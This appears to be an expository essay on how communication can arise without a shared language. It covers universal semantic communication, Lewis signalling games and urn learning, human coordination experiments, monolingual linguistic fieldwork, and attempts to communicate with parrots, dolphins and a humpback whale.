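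Bob also has to be able to check whether he has reached his goal. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, argue that he can reach a goal with every helpful partner if and only if there is a related goal that he can verify from his own side. One of their examples is Turing's test, in which Bob tries to tell which of two partners is a human and which is a computer. Whether his answer is right depends on what the partners are, which he never observes directly.

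Bob must be able to check for success in terms he already understands. He can verify a proof by calculating, and the owner of a printer can look at the page. But if the only evidence is Alice's statement that she has done what he asked, Bob first has to know which of her signals means "done", which is part of the language he is trying to learn. A sender who wants an alien civilisation to feel welcome would have this problem.

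### Success without shared meaning

Even when all these conditions hold, the theory guarantees only that Bob reaches his goal. Suppose Alice can answer questions about logical formulas but knows nothing about Hex. If answering those questions is also a PSPACE-complete problem, Bob may find an interpreter that turns each Hex position into a formula and Alice's answer into perfect advice about the position.

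Juba and Sudan were already willing to count an exchange as successful if the parties couldn't tell it from a successful one, as with the speakers who had swapped "left" and "right". Sudan defends this by arguing that if Bob can't tell which of two algorithms Alice meant to send him, they are equally useful to him. In the slides, the answer to whether Bob has learned Alice's language is "Formally No!" and "Functionally Yes!"

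This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to print a document, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what Alice thinks, such as a historian or the recipient of an alien message. It also works only if the goal includes everything Bob cares about. For example, a printer could produce perfect pages while secretly sending copies to a stranger, and Bob couldn't detect this by looking at the pages.

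Goldreich and colleagues connect their approach with philosophers such as John Dewey and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who looked for the meaning of language in what people do with it. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. The builder may need nothing more than an assistant who always brings the right thing, but people who share a language can also use old words for new purposes. A user who has found an interpreter that prints documents correctly may have to begin another search to ask the printer how much ink is left, while someone who understood the printer's language could ask without searching.

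An interpreter might also solve the problem itself, making it look as if Alice had helped. Juba and Sudan consider a teacher who wants to find out whether a student can solve problems that the teacher can already solve. If the teacher allows any method of interpreting the student's answers, one method could ignore the answers and solve the problems itself. Juba and Sudan therefore limit how much computing an interpreter may do, so that it can't solve the problems without the student.

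### A game for equals

If Alice is no more powerful than Bob, he can't test whether he understands her by getting answers he couldn't find himself. Juba and Sudan suggest that he could instead propose a game based on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, anyone can multiply 101 by 113 to get 11,413, but finding the two factors from the product takes longer, and the difference becomes enormous when the primes have hundreds of digits.

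1. Bob sends Alice a program for a one-way function *f*, with a request to pick a random *x*.
2. Alice computes *f*(*x*) and sends the result.
3. Bob tries to find *x* and fails.
4. Alice sends *x*, and Bob checks that it gives the result she sent before.

If Alice plays correctly, Bob can be almost sure that she understood at least the instruction to compute *f*, because she had to send *f*(*x*) first, and finding a suitable *x* afterwards would have been too hard for her as well. Bob can also test whether her choices look random by trying to compress them. He can then make playing this game his goal, trying hypotheses about Alice's language and rejecting those under which she doesn't play. Juba and Sudan propose that he introduce the game with a friendly message that ends, "If we manage to play this, we can become friends".

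Alice can also play alone by sending Bob a one-way message. She chooses a program *f* that expands a short random string *x* into a much longer one that looks random. She sends *f*, then *f*(*x*), and finally a record of each step in computing *f*(*x*) from *x*. Suppose *f* is 1,000 bits long, *x* is 200 and *f*(*x*) is 100,000. When Bob has received the first 101,000 bits, he can hardly compress them. The record might add another million bits, but it reveals *x*. Bob can regenerate everything else from *f* and *x*, so he can now compress the whole message to little more than 1,200 bits.

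Most messages don't suddenly become much more compressible near the end. Juba and Sudan argue that such a change would show Bob that the message isn't random, that it contains a hard puzzle and that the sender can explain the solution, which they consider a sign of intelligence. They see this as a possible alternative to Turing's test that doesn't require the other party to speak English. But Bob has to recognise that the first part is a program and work out how to run it, so he still needs suitable ideas about computing. Even if he understood the puzzle completely, he would have learned nothing about what the sender's words refer to in the world.

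The version with replies is better evidence in one respect. Bob chooses *f* himself, so Alice can't succeed by repeating a recording that someone else made. This version also gives him a reason to continue the conversation, since he can build a more complicated hypothesis on one that passes a game.

### When both parties adapt

In most of this work, Bob does all the learning. Juba and Sudan wondered whether a more active Alice would make things easier, but they couldn't find a computational example in which she did. Goldreich and colleagues later considered two parties who each have their own goal. Both reach their goals if each follows a universal strategy that is also helpful to the other.

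That last condition is difficult to guarantee. Suppose two devices each know formats A and B, and each switches format after every failure. If one starts with A and the other with B, they can keep switching forever without matching, although either would have succeeded if the other had kept its format. Goldreich and colleagues left open for which kinds of partners a strategy can be both universal and helpful. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) notes that two parties with a feedback link could even form a new language together, but leaves how much such a language could express to further research.

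## How signals gain meaning through trial and reward

The two devices that keep switching between formats A and B never match, because both react to failure in the same predictable way. If each tossed a coin after every failure instead, they would take two more rounds on average to match. The theory of signalling games studies learners like these, who start without any language and learn only through chance and reward. They usually develop a code, though not always a good one.

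### Lewis's signalling game

It is hard to see how people without a language could agree on one. As Bertrand Russell wrote in 1921, we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis argued that people can share a convention without agreeing on it, as long as each does best by following it when the others do. For example, two drivers who meet on an empty track can both keep to the right without discussing it.

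Lewis described a signalling game to apply this to language. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) describes the game with *n* states of the world, *n* signals and *n* acts.

1. Chance picks a state. The sender sees it, but the receiver doesn't.
2. The sender picks a signal.
3. The receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Exactly one act fits each state.
4. If the act fits the state, both players get a reward. Otherwise neither does.

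The smallest version has two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B), and two acts (also called 1 and 2). The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen combinations. If both states are equally likely, the players succeed this often.

| Sender's rule | A→1, B→2 | A→2, B→1 | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→A, 2→B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1→B, 2→A | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
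| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two combinations are perfect, and Lewis called them signalling systems. Swapping the two signals turns one system into the other, and nothing about the states or the signals favours either. "A" means state 1 only if both players use it that way, so its meaning is a convention. With three states there are six signalling systems, and with eight there are 40,320.

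No fixed message could work for two receivers who read A and B in opposite ways. Here, however, the receiver can change, so the players only have to arrive at the same code, and it doesn't matter which. Lewis thought they might pick one that stood out or that they had used before, but for that they would need some idea of what to expect from each other.

### Learning with urns

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms looked for a way for players to reach a code without any such expectations. His players don't reason about each other and needn't know that they are communicating. They become more likely to repeat whatever has worked, as in the model he analysed with Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues in *Learning to signal* (2009).

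The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. When state 2 comes up, the sender draws a ball at random from urn 2 and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act fits the state, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Otherwise, they add nothing.

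Here are five possible rounds. The table shows only the sender's urns, because the receiver's contain matching numbers. For example, urn A always contains as many 1s as urn 1 contains As.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Chance of success next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | success | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 51% |
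| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | failure | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 51% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | success | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | success | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | 59% |
| 5 | 1 | A | 1 | success | 2 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | 53% |

The 59% after round 4 is the average of the results for the two states. In state 1, the sender sends B with probability 2/3, and the receiver then chooses act 1 with probability 2/3. The sender sends A with probability 1/3, and the receiver then chooses act 1 with probability 1/4. The total probability of act 1 is 4/9 + 1/12, or about 53%. The same calculation for state 2 gives about 65%.

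By then the players were drifting towards a code in which A means state 2 and B means state 1. In round 5 they succeeded by luck using A for state 1, and the reward strengthened the opposite code. A success can therefore make the next one less likely.

### Why the simplest game always ends in a code

Let urn 1 contain *a* balls marked A and *b* marked B, and let urn 2 contain *c* and *d*. A little algebra gives the chance of success in the next round:

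1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The second part can't be negative, so the players never do worse than chance. They match chance when *ad* = *bc*, which means both urns contain the same proportion of As and the signal carries no information about the state. Game theorists call this babbling. The players lean towards one code if *ad* is greater than *bc* and towards the other if *ad* is smaller.

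Argiento and colleagues proved that the proportion of successes tends to 100% with probability one. The players are equally likely to end up with either of the two codes. The proof shows that whenever the players favour one code, the rewards on average strengthen that preference. Random draws keep disturbing any exact balance between the codes, so the players can't keep babbling forever. If the urns start with different numbers of balls, one code may be more likely than the other, but the players still reach a perfect one.

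The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. In Barrett's simulations, the players had usually succeeded in more than 99.9% of rounds after a million plays. In three runs out of a thousand, their success rate was still below 80%, though these runs also approached a perfect code eventually.

### Codes that stay ambiguous

With more than two states, some pairs of players never learn to signal reliably. Barrett counted a run as a failure if the players had succeeded in less than 80% of plays after a million plays.

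| States, signals and acts | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two signals as synonyms for the first state and sent the remaining signal for both of the others. The receiver responded to that shared signal with the second act 62% of the time and the third act 38% of the time. The players therefore always succeeded in the first state and succeeded half the time, on average, in the other two, for an overall success rate of two thirds. Game theorists call such a code a partial pooling equilibrium.

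Neither player can improve this code alone. The sender could use one of the synonyms for the third state, but the receiver's urn for that signal held 146,829 balls for the first act and only one for the third. The sender would almost always fail, and players in this model don't learn from failure.

More practice didn't seem to help. With four states, 19 of 100 runs were still failures after a hundred million plays. Argiento and colleagues had left open whether such imperfect codes could last forever. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* proves that players can get permanently stuck in any code that has synonyms and shared signals, provided that no signal is both a synonym and shared. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) similarly found that in models of evolution, where successful strategies become more common in a population, many starting points lead to only partial communication.

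Perfect codes are also less likely when some states are more common than others. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of these sets of odds.

| Odds of the three states | Runs that reached a perfect code | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 92 | 2/3 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 69 | 70% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 42 | 75% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 12 | 80% or 60% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0 | 90% or 80% |

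In the last row, 37 pairs succeeded 80% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the signal and always choosing the act for the most common state. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that unequal odds can lead the receiver to do this even with two states. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms draws the same conclusion for evolving populations, where signalling is no longer guaranteed to appear. This matters for warnings, because danger is usually rare. If a predator is nearby one day in a hundred, a receiver who never runs is right 99% of the time, and may learn to ignore warnings unless missing one does more harm than a false alarm.

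Small changes to the learners make a large difference. In a set of 200 runs with three states, one extra signal reduced failures from 12% to 1.5%, and two extra signals eliminated them. With four states, removing a ball after each failure raised the success rate from 78% to 99%, but removing two lowered it to 76%. Making the learners' memory imperfect worked best. Barrett randomly raised or lowered the weight of every kind of ball by up to 20% after each play, so old habits were no longer backed by hundreds of thousands of balls. All 100 runs then approached a perfect code, even with eight states.

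### Meanings no finer than the reward

Barrett also found that a simple grammar can arise. In this version, two senders both see which of four states has occurred, and each sends a 0 or a 1 without knowing what the other sent. One such signal can't distinguish four states, but in about 73% of runs the two signals together came to identify the state. For example, the first sender might separate states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, while the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.

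The first sender grouped states 1 and 2 in this run but might just as well have grouped 1 with 4 in another, so someone who deciphered the code could not infer that 1 and 2 belong together in nature. Barrett therefore warns against drawing conclusions about reality from the categories of a language that arose this way. Such categories show only which distinctions were rewarded. This somewhat weakens the hope that other minds will have words for the same natural divisions, although in a richer world some groupings would presumably earn more reward than others.

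Nor can reward separate meanings that always call for the same act, as Quine's "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" usually do.

### People with a pad that can't draw letters

People probably learn differently from the urn players. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), they seem to use something close to "win-stay, lose-shift", keeping a choice that worked and changing one that didn't. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports that when people played Lewis's games in a laboratory, signals acquired meaning in a variety of settings. Those players chose from a fixed menu of signals, but in other experiments people had to invent the signals as well.

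In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had ten pairs play a video game from separate places. Each player moved a figure around four rooms and could see only the room it was in. A pair won a round if both figures ended up in the same room, but each figure could change rooms only once. Players who couldn't communicate would win half the time, which wasn't enough to reach the target score.

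The two players in each pair could communicate only by moving a stylus on a pad. The trace drifted steadily down both players' screens and soon faded, so a letter or a drawing came out as an unrecognisable squiggle. Even so, nine of the ten pairs reached the target, after 76 minutes on average. In five-minute tests afterwards, the pairs whose results Galantucci analysed scored about 22 points with the pad and lost about 16 without it.

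Some pairs learned by using signs. A player who saw a squiggle, moved at random and found their partner there would try the same squiggle later to see what happened. Four pairs instead stopped playing and toured the rooms together, making a sign in each. They finished in 15 to 48 minutes, while the successful pairs who learned by using signs took at least 80 minutes.

Pairs used very different codes. Some numbered the rooms, others imitated the icons on the floors, and others drew a line whose position showed how far left or right a room was. That last code couldn't distinguish an upper room from the one below it, but it worked very well because players combined the sign with what they knew about their own position. An ambiguous code can therefore be good enough if its users can get the missing information from their circumstances.

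The pair that failed had played for more than 160 minutes. One player used the same sign sometimes for the room they were in and sometimes for the room they were about to enter, and ignored their partner's attempts to settle on one meaning.

### Why it helps if only one player adapts

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) tested a larger group of 76 pairs. Both players saw the same geometrical figures, such as a circle with a cross inside, and each wrote a string of letters for every figure. In each of about 60 rounds, the computer picked a figure and compared the two players' strings for it. They earned money if the strings matched, but the sender paid for each letter. After a mismatch, the players learned how their strings differed, which gave them much more information than the urn players had.

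Still, only 28 of the 57 pairs who could use up to six letters had a common code at the end of their first session. Of the 19 pairs limited to three letters, 5 did. The difference suggests that a small alphabet makes a code harder to find, though it could be due to chance.

Pairs did better when one player made most of the changes. If both adopt the other's string after a mismatch, they just swap strings and still disagree. If one player leads by keeping a fixed code for eight states, a receiver who remembers which acts have failed can make at most seven mistakes per signal, or 56 in all. Urn players with eight states, by contrast, usually fail to find a good code even after a million plays. But two strangers without a shared language may have no way to decide who should lead.

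In a later session for 17 pairs, Selten and Warglien showed 36 new figures only once each, so the players couldn't learn a separate string for every figure. Five pairs developed a grammar with one part of the string for the shape, another for the mark inside it and another for the colour. On average, they earned three times as much as the other twelve pairs. This is good evidence that people invent grammar when they need to say new things, although all the players already spoke a language with grammar.

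### Making clear that a movement is a signal

Galantucci's players knew that a squiggle on the pad came from someone who might be trying to tell them something. The players in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) did not have even this knowledge. They had to show that a signal was a signal, which is a small version of the problem of the frame message.

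Each player controlled a stick figure in a box with four coloured squares. Players could see both figures move, but only the colours in their own box. They scored a point if they finished a round on the same colour, and they aimed to score as many points in a row as possible. The colours changed at random every round, and the players could communicate only by moving their figures, which was also how they reached their squares.

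In 40 minutes, 7 of 12 pairs developed some form of communication. The best pair scored 83 points in a row, while none of the five pairs that failed to communicate scored more than 7. Most of the successful pairs developed their communication in roughly the same way.

1. Both players get into the habit of going to the same colour, often red, whenever they have it.
2. A player who has no red does something odd, such as moving back and forth or circling the box.
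3. The partner realises that this means something like "no red" and tries another colour.
4. After several rounds, they settle on blue as the alternative, and the odd movement comes to mean "blue".
5. They then quickly agree on movements for the other colours.

The first step gives each player an expectation that the other can break, though it isn't itself communication. To test how much this mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues gave 12 new pairs a version of the game in which the colour that had just scored was never available to both players in the next round, so always going to red could no longer win twice in a row. The finished codes from the first version would have worked just as well, but only 2 of the 12 pairs found one.

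Across both versions, players in 17 pairs made repetitive movements that seemed meant as signals. The partner caught on in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the other eleven. An observer evidently needs to know what an ordinary movement would be to recognise an odd one as a signal. This would be a serious difficulty with an unknown intelligence, since we might not know what it normally does. The players also had a lot in common beyond the game, including a tendency to notice red.

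### Codes that strangers can't read

A pair's success doesn't show that anyone else could use its code. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained 25 pairs of artificial agents in which a flying observer used four signals to guide a ground vehicle to a goal that only the observer could see. Partners who had trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but observers and vehicles from different pairs succeeded only 14% of the time. Relabelling the signals would close this gap if the codes differed only as Lewis's two codes do, but the best relabelling Chauhan and Bera found left at least 77% of it. Agents that draw can do better. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained separate groups to identify handwritten digits from each other's sketches. With strangers, agents that had trained alone were right 23% of the time, where guessing would give 10%, and agents from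 groups of 256 were right 90% of the time. Agents from larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the digits, so strangers could rely on resemblance as well as convention. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, found that agents built on large language models also cooperate well with new partners in several games, but these agents started with a language, unlike the others.

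### What the players share from the start

The models and experiments differ in how much of the problem they solve for the players in advance.

| | Channel | Who sends and who receives | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn learning | given | given | given |
| Selten and Warglien | given | given | given |
| Galantucci | given | left to the players | left to the players |
| Scott-Phillips and colleagues | left to the players | left to the players | left to the players |

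In all of these games, the players win or lose together, find out whether they have won, and play many rounds. Communication with an unknown intelligence might not meet any of these conditions.

The scoreboard may be the hardest to replace. Without one, each party has to judge success by its own senses, and the two may disagree. Suppose a visitor makes a sign for water and a local brings sand. The visitor keeps the sand to study it, and the local thinks the visitor is satisfied. Both learn from reward, but they learn different codes, because the local will bring sand again while the visitor looks for another sign.

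The need for repetition could also be a problem. After 1,000 plays, 95% of Barrett's runs with four states still fell short of 80% success, and after 10,000 plays, 32% still did. At one play a day, 10,000 plays would take 27 years. People learn much faster than the urn model does, but even Galantucci's players needed many rounds with the same four rooms. Trial and reward can't easily give meaning to a signal for something that happens only once.

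### When interests diverge

Lewis's players have what *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* calls "pure common interest", so neither has a reason to mislead the other. When players' interests are completely opposed, no code can last, and the only stable outcome is babbling. Suppose the receiver wins when the act fits the state and the sender wins when it doesn't. Once the receiver learns what A means, the sender does better by using it differently, and the receiver then does better by ignoring it.

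A sender and receiver whose interests only partly align can still use a vaguer code, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to guess it as closely as possible, but the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The receiver wouldn't trust an exact number, because the sender would be expected to exaggerate it. But two signals, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can work. The receiver responds by guessing the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A sender who sees a lower number prefers the first signal, and one who sees a higher number prefers the second, so neither has a reason to lie. If the sender wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, the receiver can't trust any signal.

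The players also need to believe they have a common interest. One of Galantucci's players thought at first that the game was pure luck, and barely used the pad for most of the first hour. When the experimenter pointed out that the partner mattered, the player began to suspect the partner was working for the experimenter and losing on purpose. The two did want the same thing, but they succeeded only after repeated prompting from the experimenter, who could talk to them in a language they already knew.

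## Learning a language from a partner who is present

Field linguists sometimes have to learn a language directly from its speakers, with no interpreter and no shared language. This is called monolingual fieldwork, and writers on alien contact often take it as their model. Jeffrey Punske said in Scientific American's *Disclosure Day raises a big question* (2026) that if aliens walked out of a ship, he would try to establish some basic naming terms and work from there.

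### Twenty minutes of Javanese

Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, describes a demonstration that the linguist Kenneth Pike gave in a television studio in 1977. Pike had devised the demonstration in the 1930s to convince fellow missionaries in Mexico that they could learn an unwritten language without interpreters. In the studio, he worked with a man whose language he hadn't been told, using whiteboards and a table covered with rocks, leaves, sticks and fruit.

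1. Pike greeted the man in Mixtec, a Mexican language that the man didn't know, and wrote down the reply as "Hi".
2. He held up objects and asked, presumably, what they were called. After the first two he dropped the Mixtec and just held things up expectantly.
3. He went on to colours, numbers, and nouns with possessives and adjectives.
4. He acted out events such as "I hit you" and "the stick falls" to get whole sentences.

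After twenty minutes Pike summarised the sounds and basic syntax of the language. The man then switched to English, went through the translations with him and revealed that he had been speaking Javanese.

Pike thought this was possible because "mankind is one". Thomas points out that Pike constantly used his hands, gaze, posture and face, and took for granted that the man would interpret them correctly.

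Real fieldwork takes much longer. *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language* (González Pérez, 2024) lists the steps that usually follow pointing and acting out. The linguist listens to ordinary conversations, guesses at the rules, and tests the guesses by imitating sentences and varying them. Later the linguist learns to ask about the language in that language and takes part in community life. Daniel Everett, who worked this way with the Pirahã people of Brazil, estimates that learning the language adds six months to a project. Most linguists are willing to use a shared language when there is one.

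### How a correction narrows the possibilities

Suppose a linguist points at a brown dog sitting beside its owner, and the owner says "tabo". McKenzie notes that an alien who saw a human point at a dog and name it could think the word referred to the dog's colour, its tail or the act of sitting, or that it meant "mine!". The linguist has the same problem with "tabo" and writes down eight guesses.

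The linguist then says "tabo" while pointing at two of a neighbour's animals, a black dog running past and a white goat standing still. The linguist counts the owner's reply as agreement if it is "tabo" and as a correction if it is anything else.

| What "tabo" might mean | Expected reply for the black dog | Expected reply for the goat |
|---|---|---|
| dog | tabo | another word |
| animal | tabo | tabo |
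| tail | tabo | tabo |
| look! | tabo | tabo |
| this dog's name | another word | another word |
| brown | another word | another word |
| sitting | another word | another word |
| mine | another word | another word |
| **What the owner says** | **tabo** | **miri** |

The first reply rules out the last four guesses, and the second rules out "animal", "tail" and "look!", leaving only "dog". The linguist also has a new word, "miri", to investigate next.

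The correction was essential. If the linguist had pointed only at dogs, the owner would have agreed every time, and the linguist could never have ruled out "animal" as the meaning. Gold's learners had the same difficulty with positive examples. Thomas notes that speakers who correct a linguist's mistakes provide negative evidence and also show which mistakes they think are worth correcting.

New guesses can turn up at any point. When the linguist points at a puppy, the owner says "tabo ni". "Ni" could mean "young", "small" or "that's right". If the owner then calls a small adult dog just "tabo", "young" becomes the best guess, but "that's right" is still possible, since people don't say it every time they agree. "Tabo" could also mean "undetached dog parts", which would pass all of these tests, as Quine pointed out for rabbits.

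The procedure also depends on what the owner means by repeating a word. A polite owner might repeat whatever a guest says, and the linguist would then accept wrong guesses. Thomas mentions the related risk that speakers may simplify their language for a learner without the learner realising.

### What pointing misses

Everett tried many times to get the Pirahã words for "left hand" and "right hand". Then, on a walk in the jungle, he heard one speaker tell another to turn "upriver", although there was no river nearby. He realised that the Pirahã give directions by the river rather than by their own bodies. Thomas uses the story to criticise demonstrations like Pike's, which assume that each thing the linguist holds up or acts out has a simple equivalent in the other language.

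Overhearing people can also reveal grammar. González Pérez reports that fourteen months of formal research hadn't produced a single Pirahã relative clause, but Everett found some by listening to people talk to each other. A visitor who met only one alien, or met aliens only in formal sessions, wouldn't have this source of information.

Even with a human partner, a skilled linguist can fail to learn a language. In 1915 Edward Sapir worked with a man known as Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana. Sapir had already studied other dialects of Yana, but he made little progress and blamed Ishi's poor English. Thomas instead blames Sapir's reliance on translation, though Ishi was also ill and died soon afterwards. The two men had little language in common, but both knew what a family was, and Sapir's most successful idea was to arrange paper clips on a table as a family tree, using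 different colours for men and women. This gave him a set of kinship terms that seemed consistent.

### Signals that humans can't perceive

In Vakoch and Punske's collection, Claire Bowern, who wrote a practical guide to linguistic fieldwork, considers how linguists would have to adapt the basic components of fieldwork for aliens. According to a review of the book, she finds linguists badly unprepared, partly because nobody sells ready-made recorders for signals that humans can't perceive, and partly because linguists aren't yet very good at documenting human languages. Much more investment in tools and training is needed, according to the review.

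Without a suitable recorder, the linguist's notes could contain errors as well as gaps. Suppose the words for "dog" and "goat" differed only in a part too high-pitched for humans to hear. The linguist would point at the goat, hear what sounded like "tabo" again, and conclude that the word meant "animal". The linguist would have mistaken the owner's correction for agreement.

A language of smells would be even harder to learn. Punske points out that smells linger, unlike sounds and gestures, so a species that used them could layer one signal on another. A linguist who asked about a second object might still be smelling the answer about the first.

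The linguist also has to reply. Jessica Coon, a linguist who advised the makers of the film *Arrival*, said in Popular Science's *If aliens invaded, how would we talk to them?* that spoken language was a "nonstarter" for the film's heroine because she couldn't produce the aliens' sounds. The heroine made progress with their writing instead. A loudspeaker might be able to produce such sounds, if the linguist knew which of their features mattered.

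### What the two people already share

Similar bodies make the first lessons possible. Fieldworkers often begin with the names of body parts, and Pike could act out "I hit you" because the man watching him had arms too. An alien without limbs might see the movement but not understand the action. The two parties could instead use objects, such as a falling stick that both can observe, but that leaves out most of what people talk about. Having a similar body is probably the condition for fieldwork that an arbitrary intelligence is least likely to meet, because bodies vary so much even on Earth.

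Pointing also requires joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. Human babies usually start pointing at around one year old. Wittgenstein imagined someone who naturally responded to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist, and nothing in the gesture shows that this is wrong. Dogs often follow a human's pointing hand better than chimpanzees do, although chimpanzees are much more closely related to us, so the skill seems to depend on more than general intelligence. A species that works in groups would presumably have some way of directing attention, but a visitor would have to discover what it was.

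Shared needs give both sides a reason to keep trying. McKenzie mentions that Jacques Cartier's expedition collected word lists in the sixteenth century from villages along the St Lawrence River. The lists include words for people, plants, animals and tools, and with these and many gestures the two groups could exchange some kinds of information. Traders and workers without a common language have often developed pidgins, simplified languages that draw on the languages of both sides. Any intelligence presumably needs energy and materials, but it may not need anything from us.

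Human languages also resemble each other. In Nautilus' *The Scientist Who Helped Amy Adams Talk to Aliens in Arrival*, Coon says that a linguist has a huge advantage even with a completely unstudied language, because human languages follow certain trends. In *Alien Speak*, she compares the task in the film with her first fieldwork in a Mayan village, where she had "Universal Grammar" on her side. Linguists who reject universal grammar could still agree that the trends help.

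The philosophical essay *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?* (2024) argues that humans and aliens will need a great deal of luck to understand each other unless they happen to develop similar forms of life. "Form of life" is Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which language is used.

That may be right about a whole language, but one shared activity can support a small code. In northern Mozambique, honey-hunters use a trill followed by a grunt to call honeyguides, wild birds that lead them to bees' nests. The hunters take the honey and the birds eat the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that the call more than tripled the hunters' chance of being led to a nest, to 54%, compared with other sounds. Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a whistle instead, and a later experiment found that the birds in each place respond better to the local signal. The birds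 and the hunters live very differently, but the code works because both want the nest opened.

### A parrot that watched the lesson

Irene Pepperberg taught an African grey parrot called Alex to use English words by letting him watch other people's lessons. Her model/rival method needs two people and an object that interests the parrot.

1. The trainer holds up the object and asks the second person what it is.
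2. If the second person gives the right name, they get the object. If they deliberately make a mistake, the trainer scolds them and takes it out of sight.
3. The two people swap roles, so the parrot sees that anyone can ask or answer.
4. The parrot joins in, and gets the object when it says something close to the right word.

The second person is a model for the parrot's behaviour and a rival for the trainer's attention. The reward is always the thing the word names, so a parrot that says "cork" gets a cork and not a nut. This links the word directly to the object and shows the parrot why the word might be worth using.

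Alex, a grey parrot, learned to name about fifty objects, as well as several colours and shapes. When shown a green wooden triangle, he could usually name its colour or its shape, depending on which he was asked for. This is hard to explain if he had learned only one sound for each object. But the lessons took years, and Alex was learning part of a human code from people who controlled what he was given.

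Freudenthal also expected his readers to learn from watching a dialogue. Pepperberg's parrots evidently learned from something similar, but they could see and hold what the people were talking about. In later experiments, young parrots learned words from live lessons but not from sound recordings or from videos they watched alone. In Vakoch and Punske's collection, Pepperberg describes a training procedure that people could adapt to establish communication with aliens. The experiments with recordings suggest that the procedure would work best face to face.

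### Dolphins and mixed codes

Denise Herzing has studied wild spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. To try two-way communication with them, she and her colleagues invented whistles for things the dolphins like to play with, such as scarves and sargassum seaweed. Divers wear a computer that plays these whistles and is designed to detect imitations of them. Two divers pass a scarf back and forth while playing its whistle, hoping a dolphin will copy the whistle to ask for the scarf. Like Pepperberg's parrots, the dolphins can watch others use the code before trying it themselves.

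In 2013 the computer identified one dolphin's whistle as the one invented for sargassum, a seaweed. A single match could be a coincidence, or the dolphin could have imitated the sound without connecting it with the seaweed. It would be better evidence if a dolphin whistled for several objects and lost interest when a diver brought the wrong one.

The whistles belong neither to the dolphins' own communication nor to any human language. In a chapter in the same collection, Herzing suggests looking at how species on Earth communicate with each other. According to the review, species create a sort of pidgin far more often than they adopt another species' existing system. For example, when bottlenose dolphins and the smaller Guiana dolphins meet off Costa Rica, their calls take on features in between those of each species' usual calls. The biologist who reported this in 2010 couldn't tell whether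 both species were changing their calls or only one.

If aliens behaved in the same way, the first shared code might be easy to learn, because both sides would have built it to communicate with each other. But learning it would teach us little about the language the aliens use among themselves, just as a dolphin that knew the whistle for "scarf" would not know any English.

### Thirty-eight calls to a humpback whale

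*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, 2023) describes an exchange with a humpback whale that used one of the species' own calls. On 18 August 2021, McCowan's team recorded a "whup", a call humpbacks are thought to use to keep in contact, from a group of nine whales off Alaska. The next day the team played the recording through an underwater speaker. After three playbacks, a whale called Twain, who was at least 38 years old and had been in the group the day before, began to answer.

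Over twenty minutes the team played the call 38 times and recorded 36 whups from Twain, who stayed within about 100 metres of the boat. They recorded no whups in the twenty minutes before or after.

The team could change only the timing of the playbacks, so they used timing to measure Twain's response. They compared the wait before each playback with the wait before her reply, and counted a match if the ratio between them was from 41:59 to 50:50. If the playback came after 10 seconds, for instance, a reply after 12 seconds would match, but one after 20 wouldn't.

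Observers who didn't know how the experiment worked took notes on Twain's movements and breathing. The team used these notes to divide the encounter into phases of engagement, agitation and disengagement. By McCowan's figures, Twain was 9.9 times more likely to match the playback's timing in the first phase than in the second. In the second phase she began to breathe out in wheezy blows, which can be a sign of agitation, and in the third she swam away. A team member suggests in the Safina Center's *"Conversing" With a Humpback Whale Named Twain* that hearing the same call repeatedly may have frustrated her.

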